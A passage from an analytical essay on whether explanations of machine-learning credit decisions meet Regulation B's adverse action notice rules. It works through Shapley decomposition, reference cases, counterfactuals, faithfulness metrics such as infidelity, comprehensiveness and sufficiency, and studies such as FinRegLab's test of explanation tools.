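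Anyone testing such a reason against the model first needs to know what it means. It could mean that utilisation accounts for much of the gap between this applicant and an approved one, or that the lender would have approved the loan if utilisation had been lower. One of these can be true while the other is false.

### The duty under Regulation B

Regulation B requires a lender to state specific reasons and to indicate the principal ones. Writing only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. According to the part on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

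If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors in that system, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile" in the CFPB's example, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

The interpretation also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both the scored factors and the officer's review.

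The rule is much less exact about how to select the reasons. It sets no number, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. To select the reasons, it may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

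These comparisons suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately and adds them up. They are harder to apply to a model in which the effect of one factor depends on another, because a factor then has no score of its own to compare with an average.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB had said that lenders could not use a model so complex that it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A footnote added that because post hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. The footnote came close to requiring a test but didn't describe one.

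The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The legal duty did not change, because the circular's conclusions were based on the statute and the regulation, which both remained in force. But lenders probably have less reason to expect the CFPB to ask how they validated their explanations.

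The following April, the CFPB amended the regulation itself. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to neutral lending criteria that disproportionately harmed a protected group. It did not change the section on notices, and the wording on reasons in the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended from 21 July 2026, is also unchanged.

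Lenders must therefore describe the factors as accurately as before, but applicants can do less with the description. Suppose a woman learns that a lender refused her because of a factor that excludes more women than men. Under the amended regulation, that disparity isn't enough to show discrimination. She would need to show that the lender designed or applied the factor intending to disadvantage women.

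### The procedure proposed at Wells Fargo

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to select reasons when factors interact. The lender groups the inputs into factors, chooses an approved reference case, divides the difference in score between that case and the refused applicant among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Nair, Feng and colleagues worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

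The score here is the log-odds of default, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant will default. A higher score means a higher predicted risk. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, and a probability of 25% gives about −1.10.

Grouping is useful because several inputs often measure nearly the same thing. Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated records of credit card customers. Three of its ten inputs concerned late payments. Changing only one of these can create an impossible applicant, such as one with two accounts overdue in the past six months but none in the past twelve. The model's output for such an applicant is unreliable because nobody like that appears in the data. Treating the three inputs as a single factor avoids this problem.

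To divide the difference in score, they used a method called Baseline Shapley. It starts from the reference case and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score rises at each switch. If factors interact, the rise depends on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all possible orders. With two factors, the contribution of factor 1 is:

*E*₁ = ½[*f*(*d*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *a*₂)] + ½[*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*a*₁, *d*₂)]

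Here *f* is the score, *d* stands for the declined applicant's values and *a* for those of the approved reference case. The opening bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 while factor 2 is still at its reference value, and the other bracket is its effect once factor 2 has switched. For *K* factors, the formula becomes:

*E*ₖ = Σ [|*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*!] × [*f*(*S* and *k*) − *f*(*S*)]

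The sum runs over every set *S* of factors that doesn't include *k*. *f*(*S*) is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *k*. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores. The calculation requires 2ᴷ scores from the model, which the researchers consider manageable for up to about 20 factors.

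In the demonstration, the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. The reference case combines the 75th percentile of each input and has a default probability of 1.6%, which is a score of −4.12. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%, which is a score of −0.88. Length of credit history contributes 1.93 of the 3.24 difference between the scores, and inquiries (lenders' requests to see the applicant's credit record) contribute 1.17. Balances and utilisation add very little, and late payments add nothing. A two-reason notice would list length of credit history and inquiries.

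Grouping the inputs changes the reasons given to another applicant in the same demonstration. If the method treats all ten inputs separately, the two largest contributions are 1.85 for the number of accounts overdue in the past year and 1.71 for the amount overdue. Length of credit history comes third with 1.57, so a two-reason notice would cite late payments twice and omit credit history. After grouping, late payments contribute 4.48 and credit history comes second with 1.79, so the notice would include both, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

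A group can also be too broad to be useful. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group of inputs about revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit. An applicant would respond differently to each. A lender also can't get a group's contribution by adding up those of its separate inputs, so it has to choose the groups before doing the calculation.

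### A notice that omits the most useful correction

Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four factors to question whether the largest contributions are the right reasons to disclose. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4 above the reference case, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency, a record of missed payments, adds 3 whatever else is in the file, and inquiries add 2.5, for a total increase of 9.5.

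The four factors can switch in 24 orders. Delinquency and inquiries each have the same effect in every order, so Baseline Shapley assigns them 3 and 2.5. Utilisation adds 4 in the 12 orders where it switches after credit history and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 2. By the same reasoning, credit history also gets 2. A two-reason notice therefore lists delinquency and inquiries and leaves out both factors that interact.

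Suppose also that the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 above the reference case. If the applicant corrects only her utilisation, the interaction disappears, her score falls to 5.5, and the lender approves the loan. Correcting only the delinquency leaves her at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries leaves her at 7. She could therefore get the loan by correcting utilisation alone, which the notice omits, but not by correcting just one of the reasons it lists.

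Ranking factors by how much the score falls when each changes alone can also fail, in a case Shanklin and colleagues describe. If the model adds the same penalty of 4 when *either* credit history is short or utilisation is high, and nothing further when both are true, an applicant with both problems who corrects only one still has the penalty. The ranking would therefore give both factors zero and omit the largest penalty in the file.

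Baseline Shapley gives exactly the same contributions for this model as for the original one. Whichever of the two factors switches first now adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each still averages 2. The corrections have very different results:

| What the applicant corrects | Penalty of 4 only if both are present | Penalty of 4 if either is present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.5, refused | 9.5, refused |
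| Utilisation | 5.5, approved | 9.5, refused |
| Credit history | 5.5, approved | 9.5, refused |
| Delinquency | 6.5, refused | 6.5, refused |
| Inquiries | 7, refused | 7, refused |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4, approved | 4, approved |
| Utilisation and credit history | 5.5, approved | 5.5, approved |

The notice naming delinquency and inquiries is accurate for both models if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference from the reference case. If it means the factors that would lower the score most if corrected alone, the notice is accurate for the either-or model but wrong for the original.

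Regulation B doesn't settle which meaning is correct. The model scores all four factors, so any selection from them satisfies the requirement to name factors "actually considered or scored". The regulation also bans omitting a principal reason, but this doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't define "principal". With just four factors, the lender could list them all to avoid omitting one. But many models have more than four, and even from the full list the applicant wouldn't learn that lower utilisation would have been enough. The lender doesn't have to explain such an interaction, though it could easily add a sentence about it.

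### Choosing the reference case

The reference case can change the reasons even when the factors don't interact. Suppose a scorecard gives a refused applicant 3 risk points for a short credit history and 2 for high utilisation. Excellent applicants get no points for either, so compared with them, credit history is the main reason. Barely approved applicants average 2.5 points for credit history and 0.5 for utilisation. The refused applicant has only 0.5 more points than they do for credit history but 1.5 more for utilisation, so utilisation is the main reason. An applicant who reads "short credit history" can't tell which comparison the lender made.

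Nair and colleagues leave the choice to the lender. They report that lenders commonly use values at or near the most favourable, and suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. A lender could also use the approved profile closest to the refused applicant's, which would show her the smallest changes she needs to make. The search for that profile could be limited to factors that applicants can change more easily.

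In the demonstration, the reference case is the 75th-percentile profile, which is 3.02 below the refusal threshold in log-odds. The applicant, with a 29.4% probability of default, is only 0.22 above it. About 93% of the difference that the method divides among the factors therefore lies on the approved side of the threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused her, but the contributions mostly explain why she isn't an excellent customer.

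Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference case close to the threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's example methods uses applicants who only just passed. A nearby reference case also shows applicants what they needed to qualify. The argument is persuasive as a recommendation but hard to turn into a legal requirement, because the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

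A very close reference case has its own disadvantages. The nearest approved profile is uncertain because the threshold's position among the inputs depends on a model estimated from data. The profile also varies between applicants, which Nair and colleagues think could be hard to explain to customers. Lenders can rely less on a single profile by averaging the contributions over several approved applicants, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does, but they still have to choose those applicants and decide how to weight them. Those choices may be inappropriate even if the contributions add up exactly.

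### The competing purposes of a notice

The purpose of the notice could help settle what it should claim, but the notice has more than one purpose. According to the CFPB circular, which draws on court rulings and a 1976 Senate report, the notice is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating by making them explain their decisions, to teach applicants how to improve their credit standing, and to let applicants correct decisions based on wrong information.

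To help applicants correct errors, a notice should name the factors where an error would most affect the decision. Suppose a card company reported a credit limit far below the applicant's real one, making her utilisation look high. In the original four-factor example, correcting the limit would get her approved, but a notice about delinquency and inquiries gives her no reason to check it.

What the applicant can change also matters for education. She may be able to reduce her utilisation by paying off a balance, but a longer credit history mostly takes time. A lender that wants to give useful advice might therefore leave credit history out.

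If the aim is to deter discrimination, leaving out factors people can't change would be a serious mistake, because those include national origin and age. Ranking reasons by the size of their contribution can also hide discrimination. If the model unlawfully used national origin and it made only the fifth-largest contribution, a four-reason notice wouldn't mention it. A lender that discriminates deliberately can also list a harmless reason instead, so the deterrent depends on somebody checking the notice against the model. Shanklin and colleagues treat accuracy as essential to deterring discrimination for the same reason.

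No selection rule serves all three purposes equally well. Baseline Shapley counts a joint effect once and divides it evenly, which seems a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a score, but it is a weaker basis for telling applicants what to check or change.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation makes a more definite claim. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result in future without learning how the model works. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible, which the paper calls finding the "closest possible world".

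Anyone with access to the model can check the main claim by changing the stated inputs and running the model again. In the original four-factor example, "we would have approved you if your utilisation had matched the reference case" is true, because the score would have been 5.5, but it is false in the either-or version. Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish two models with identical Shapley contributions.

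The claim that a change is the *smallest* one is harder to check. In the original example, correcting either utilisation or credit history would win approval. The lender has to compare percentage points of utilisation with years of credit history to decide which change is smaller, and Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a way to measure the size of a change.

They also acknowledge that a single counterfactual may involve a factor that is recorded correctly and that the person can't change, even though a different change would have worked. They propose giving several varied counterfactuals. For the four-factor applicant, these could be lower utilisation, a longer credit history, or correcting both the delinquency and the inquiries. Together they include every factor that raised her score, but they make the notice longer.

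### Hidden assumptions and possible replies

Counterfactual explanations and lists of principal reasons both select only a few factors. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that their usefulness depends on easily overlooked assumptions.

One assumption behind these reasons is that changing a factor corresponds clearly to something a person can do. Someone might raise her income to £45,000 by changing jobs, but this could also shorten her time with her current employer, which the model may count against her. The lender can partly address this problem by considering only changes that people can make, as Nair and colleagues suggest, and by including the likely side effects when it reruns the model. But it will often have to guess the side effects, and it still needs to disclose any unchangeable factors that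 affected the decision.

Another assumption is that the data alone can show how to compare changes in different factors. A lender might measure each change against how widely that factor varies among its customers, but changes of equal size on this scale may not be equally hard to make. An applicant may need years to raise their income by a typical amount, but only one payment to lower their credit utilisation by a typical amount. Offering several counterfactuals makes it less important to find a single correct scale, because applicants can compare the options themselves.

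Barocas and colleagues also question whether the factors matter only to the loan decision. Taking a second job could win someone a loan but leave them no time to care for a parent. This is a good objection to presenting a counterfactual as advice, but a weaker one to the factual claim that a higher income would have led to approval, which stays true whether or not the applicant should try to earn more.

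The same distinction applies to the assumption that the model stays the same over time. If the lender replaces its model before the applicant reapplies, the old explanation still accurately describes the old decision, but it may be worthless as a guide to the next application. It would be more useful if the lender dated the notice or promised to honour the old criteria for some months.

Both kinds of explanation also assume a monotonic model, in which increasing a factor always moves the score in the same direction. Otherwise, a refused applicant could be approved with an income of £45,000 but refused again with £50,000. Nair and colleagues think lenders should build monotonicity into their models wherever credit experts expect it. They did so for six of the ten inputs in their demonstration. The other four included balances and utilisation, and the predicted risk could both rise and fall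 as these increased, so their solution covers only some of the factors that a notice might name.

Finally, many explanations treat the outcome as a yes or no, although loans come with different interest rates and limits. An applicant who makes the smallest change needed for approval may get expensive credit. A counterfactual can also describe a change that leads to a particular score or interest rate. In the four-factor example, correcting the delinquency alone wouldn't get the loan approved, but it would lower the score by 3 and might greatly affect the price of a later loan.

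These replies require the lender to make more choices on the applicant's behalf. Barocas and colleagues see this as a paradox, because such explanations are meant to respect people's autonomy. To choose a useful explanation, the lender has to assume what an applicant is able and willing to change, or ask for more information about her life. The choice also gives the lender considerable power. The Finnish man's lender, for example, could perhaps have cited only his income. Disclosing more would limit that power, but each additional counterfactual reveals more about a model that the lender may want to keep secret.

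A lender can limit its discretion without revealing the model to applicants. Before it assesses applications, it can record how it groups inputs, which reference case it uses, how it selects reasons, and what it means by a "principal reason". An auditor with access to the model would then have a definite claim to test for each notice.

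## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The engineer in the sepsis example tested behavioural faithfulness by hand, rerunning the model on altered records. Researchers have turned this idea into many measures that score explanations, but two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Shanklin and colleagues write *x* for the inputs of the case and *s*(*x*) for its score. A higher score means more support for the outcome being explained, such as a refusal.

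Explanation infidelity applies to feature attributions. The tester changes the inputs by some amount *I*, drawn at random from a stated range of changes, and compares the resulting change in the score with the change that the attribution predicts:

infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ* is the list of contributions, and *φ* · *I* multiplies each contribution by the change in its factor and adds the results. If the tester only switches factors from the applicant's value to the reference value, *φ* · *I* is the sum of the switched factors' contributions. If an attribution gives delinquency 3 points and switching delinquency lowers the score by 3, the error is zero. If the score falls by 1 instead, the squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4. Lower infidelity is better, and a perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero.

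Comprehensiveness applies to a list of reasons, *R*. The tester removes the named factors, leaves the rest of the case alone, and records how far the score falls:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

A large drop in the score when the named factors are removed is a good result, because it shows that the score depended on them. The measure comes from research on text, where removing a factor means deleting words. For a loan, the tester can instead replace the applicant's value for each factor with the value from the reference case.

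Sufficiency reverses the procedure. The tester keeps the named factors and removes everything else:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* only)

Now a small loss is good, because it shows that the named factors could nearly produce the score by themselves.

These measures show which of two explanations matches the model better, but none has a passing score. A tester who has only one explanation therefore needs something to compare it with, such as a list of randomly chosen factors.

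### Opposite rankings of two loan notices

To prove that the three measures can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model with four yes-or-no inputs and give three attributions of the same output. Each attribution does best on a different measure. The model isn't especially strange, since switching on an input never lowers the model's score.

Their loan example shows the same conflict, though their paper does not include this calculation. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds, delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, so her total is 9.5 above the reference case. The table gives test results for four possible two-reason notices on the log-odds scale.

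| Reasons in the notice | Drop when these are removed (higher is better) | Loss when only these remain (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 6.5 | 7 |
| Utilisation and credit history | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice naming utilisation and delinquency scores higher on comprehensiveness than the one naming delinquency and inquiries, by 7 to 5.5. It does worse on sufficiency, where its loss is 6.5 and the other notice's is 4. The joint penalty depends on both utilisation and the short credit history, so it disappears when utilisation is removed and also when utilisation is kept without the short history. Converting the log-odds to probabilities would change the numbers but neither ranking.

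### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by expressing faithfulness measures in a common formula. It consists of a set of comparisons, a rule for assessing the model's response to each comparison, and a way of combining the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some test whether attributions predict changes in the score, some test whether disturbing the named factors changes the score, and the others test whether the named factors alone are enough to maintain it.

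Even a single measure can rank two explanations differently depending on which comparisons the tester chooses. In the loan example, Baseline Shapley gives credit history and utilisation 2 points each. A rival attribution might give each of them 4, because correcting either one alone lowers the score by 4. If the tester switches one factor at a time, the rival predicts every change correctly and has an infidelity of zero, while Baseline Shapley is wrong by 2 for each of these two interacting factors and has an infidelity of 2. If the tester switches all four factors together, Baseline Shapley correctly predicts a fall of 9.5, while the rival predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

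The result also depends on whether the tester measures the change in score, as the table above does, or checks whether the decision changes. The lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 points above the reference case. Removing the factors named in either of the two competing notices would get the applicant approved, so both notices pass on comprehensiveness if the test is whether the decision changes. Both fail on sufficiency, as would any two-reason notice, because no pair of factors adds more than 5.5 points on its own.

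Testers usually average the results, which can hide a serious error in one comparison behind many good ones. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, checks whether replacing a factor changes the score more when its listed contribution is larger. An attribution with every number doubled would get the same mark as the correct one. This doesn't matter much if the lender uses the numbers only to rank reasons, but it would matter if an applicant read them as points she could gain.

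### Unreliable measures or different claims

These conflicts may mean that the measures themselves are poor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a checklist for reporting attributions, describes a test of the measures by Tomsett and colleagues. Several popular ones correlated only weakly across explanation methods, and some depended strongly on settings that their inventors hadn't documented. The survey recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

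Shanklin and colleagues favour another reading, in which a list of reasons can have several meanings and each measure tests a different one. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify which meaning to test, so that choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

The loan example supports them because it contains no measurement error. The exact score can be calculated for every combination of factors, and the two measures still disagree. But their argument doesn't show that the measures work well in practice. An infidelity result that varies whenever the tester draws a new sample of changes is unreliable, whatever claim it is meant to test.

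A tester can partly separate the two problems by repeating each measure with new random draws and slightly different settings. If the result keeps changing, the measure is unreliable for that model. If two measures give steady results but still conflict, they are probably testing different claims, and their average would have no clear meaning. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant looking for an error in her file, because it tests whether the refusal depended on the stated factors, while sufficiency is more useful to a court that wants to know whether the stated reasons could justify the refusal by themselves.

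### Why LIME can give a new answer on each run

The methods that produce explanations involve similar choices. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains one case by generating artificial cases near it and running the original model on them. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the results, giving the closest cases the most weight, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the attribution.

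LIME generates its artificial cases at random, so another run can produce different coefficients. Suppose a credit model adds 2 points of risk once utilisation passes 60%, and the applicant is at 58%. A run will show a strong effect of utilisation if it happens to generate many cases above 60%, and a weak one if it generates few. Generating more cases makes the coefficients more stable, but they will still depend on what LIME counts as near the applicant. Utilisation has no effect within one percentage point of the applicant's 58%, but a large effect within ten.

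Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME their lowest mark for stability because of this randomness. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) note in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* that many explanation methods are unstable when the input changes slightly or when the program starts from a different random seed, the number that fixes its random choices.

A lender can make LIME repeatable by always using the same random seed, but the reasons it gives may still depend on which seed was chosen. A better check is to run LIME with many seeds and see whether the main reasons stay the same. Without this check, a lender could also rerun LIME until it ranked a convenient reason first.

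### Disagreement between methods

Even without random variation, different explanation methods often give different reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results differ. The interviewees cared about which factors ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Nearly all thought the numbers assigned to the factors weren't comparable between methods.

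The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as an input changes. They used data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One measure of agreement was the share of top factors that two methods had in common. Others also required the factors to have the same rank or direction. For methods that rely on random samples, they used either enough samples for the results to settle or far more than usual, so randomness probably explains little of what they found.

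For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which factors came in the top five, but there were only seven factors, so any two lists of five had to share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 factors. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top words at the same rank. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of almost zero when they ranked individual pixels.

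Some of this disagreement doesn't mean that any method is wrong. On the defendant data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a reference case to the actual input, agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One would expect this pattern if the first pair describes the effect of a tiny change and the second divides up the whole score.

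In practice, people often don't know which explanation to choose when explanations disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Later work has tried to remove the disagreement or to test the methods more directly. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer adjust the amount of disagreement. This might make a model easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark based on unit tests, which programmers use to check small pieces of behaviour separately. It also starts from the disagreement problem, and describes infidelity as a measure of faithfulness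 and sensitivity to small changes as a measure of robustness.

### What attributions can't show about nearby changes

A refused applicant who reads that utilisation added 2 points may conclude that lowering it a little would help her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a guess. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. A complete method gives contributions that add up to the difference between the score and the average score of the reference cases. When factors don't interact, a linear method gives each one the contribution it would have if considered alone.

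For example, suppose a model predicts risk from income alone, the applicant earns £30,000 and the reference case earns £80,000. Completeness requires income's contribution to equal the difference between the two scores. Changing the model's predictions around £80,000, but not those around £30,000, could therefore make the contribution any number, yet a small pay rise would have the same effect on the applicant's score as before. So the contribution can't show whether that pay rise would help or hurt the applicant.

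The general theorem treats the question as a test between two hypotheses, for example that raising a factor increases the score and that raising it decreases the score. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

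when both are measured on the least favourable models. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better. The theorem assumes that at least some of the reference cases lie outside the range of nearby changes and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend in the required way. Neural networks usually are, but a linear scorecard isn't.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether these worst cases are rare. They studied a family of simple curves and showed that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and half of them. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 examples per network, they moved each factor they tested up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the better direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better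 than chance. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images.

The contributions can still divide the difference between two scores correctly. A lender that has made its model monotonic knows in advance which direction of change helps, but not by how much. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, if an applicant wants to know whether lower utilisation would help, the lender can lower that input and see how the score changes.

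*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, this time for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs rather than for flexible models. No list of contributions from individual inputs can represent these functions correctly, but attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where individual ones fail. This gives lenders another reason to group related inputs before choosing which reasons to state, besides avoiding impossible applicants.

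### Randomising the model

A much weaker requirement is that an explanation should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. In one check, they replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. If a map stays the same after either change, it can't reflect what the model learned.

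The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, a bird was still visible in its map, so someone looking at it would probably have thought the explanation still worked, but the pattern of positive and negative values had lost almost all resemblance to the original.

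However, the result of this check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images. A method may therefore fail partly because of the test images, for instance if the object fills so much of the picture that even a random model's map highlights it.

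Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map of random dots would also pass if the dots changed with the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues designed the check for any kind of explanation, so a lender could adapt it. The lender could shuffle the repayment records in its training data, train a second model on them and generate notices for the same applicants. If most applicants received the same reasons as before, those reasons would not depend on what the original model had learned about repayment.

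### FinRegLab's test of credit explanation tools

The most relevant experiment for adverse action notices is in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), from FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology. The researchers used the records of a national credit bureau to build simple credit card default models with few inputs and complex ones with 652. They selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10%, treated them as refused, and had each explanation tool name four factors behind each refusal. Five companies supplied answers for this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

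Nobody knew the correct reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, they checked whether the model would approve other applicants with similar values for the four named factors. If it approved many of them, some other factor must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they moved the four factors in a favourable direction and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen factors for comparison.

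The table gives average results for a logistic regression and for the complex models. The SHAP row covers the four tools that selected the factors with the largest positive contributions to risk.

| Source of the four factors | Similar applicants approved, complex models (lower is better) | Refusals reversed by changing the factors, complex models (higher is better) | Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
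| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which was barely better than chance. Changing the factors that LIME named sometimes increased the predicted risk. Results also depended on how a tool ranked the factors. Two other tools used SHAP but did worse. They ranked factors by the size of their contribution and ignored its sign, so they could name a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her.

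The two tests gave conflicting results for the logistic regression. SHAP did better on the neighbour test, and LIME did better on the perturbation test. The neighbour test resembles sufficiency, because it checks whether the named factors go with a refusal when other things vary, and the perturbation test resembles comprehensiveness. So the conflict in the loan example isn't just a product of its invented numbers.

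The experiment also makes disagreement between methods look less serious for lending. The tools that did well identified many of the same factors, and much of their remaining disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs into broader categories. For example, one tool might identify the change in all monthly balances and another the change in store card balances, but a notice would probably give the same reason for both. The successful tools shared few factors with the unsuccessful ones, so taking a vote among all the available tools could make the reasons worse.

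Blattner and colleagues did not test the final step, in which a lender turns factors into the wording of a notice. Their models were also less refined than those that lenders use. Even with the best tool for the complex models, improving the factors it identified would have reversed only 15% of the refusals. Many applicants were far above the threshold, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, any four may have only a small effect. The researchers think the full effect appears only when correlated inputs change together.

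### Applicants who couldn't exist

Changing inputs separately can create impossible applicants, which Nair and colleagues avoid by grouping inputs. Faithfulness tests can also create unrealistic inputs. If a model's score drops sharply after half the words in a sentence are deleted, the model may have relied on those words, or it may just handle broken sentences badly. This problem can affect infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and it is often worst for sufficiency, which removes nearly all of the input.

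LIME and SHAP both query models with artificial cases, which a dishonest lender could exploit. The lender could build a model that recognises artificial applicants and scores them on harmless factors, while scoring real people on forbidden ones. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work which found that explanations from such methods could be manipulated in this general way.

A tester can make the test cases more realistic in several ways, each of which changes what the test shows. The tester can take replacement values from real applicants, but one applicant's income and another's debt may still make an impossible combination. Changing related inputs together avoids many of these combinations, but then the test shows only the inputs' combined effect. If the tester changes everything that usually varies with a factor, the test may attribute influence to a factor that the model ignores.

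FinRegLab's neighbour test uses only real applicants, so its cases are realistic. But these applicants differ from the refused applicant in many other ways, so the comparison shows association and not the effect of a change. ROAR ("Remove and Retrain") removes the supposedly important inputs from the data and trains a new model without them, so the new model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. However, it is not the model that made the decision, and it may have learned to use a substitute for the missing input.

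For a loan notice, it seems best to start with changes that could occur in a real file, such as correcting a credit limit and the utilisation figure that depends on it. The tester can then compare the results with those from a second method of replacing values. A reason that passes only on impossible test cases has little support.

### Evidence from inside the model

Even perfect results on all these tests could leave the model's internal process unknown. Each patient got the same score from both sepsis models described earlier, although one uses a lookup table of hours and the other works out how unusual an order is for the ward. If the ward moved its routine blood tests from 06:00 to 03:00, the first model would still treat an order at 03:10 as alarming, while the second might not. A behavioural test would reveal this difference only if the tester thought to vary the ward's timetable.

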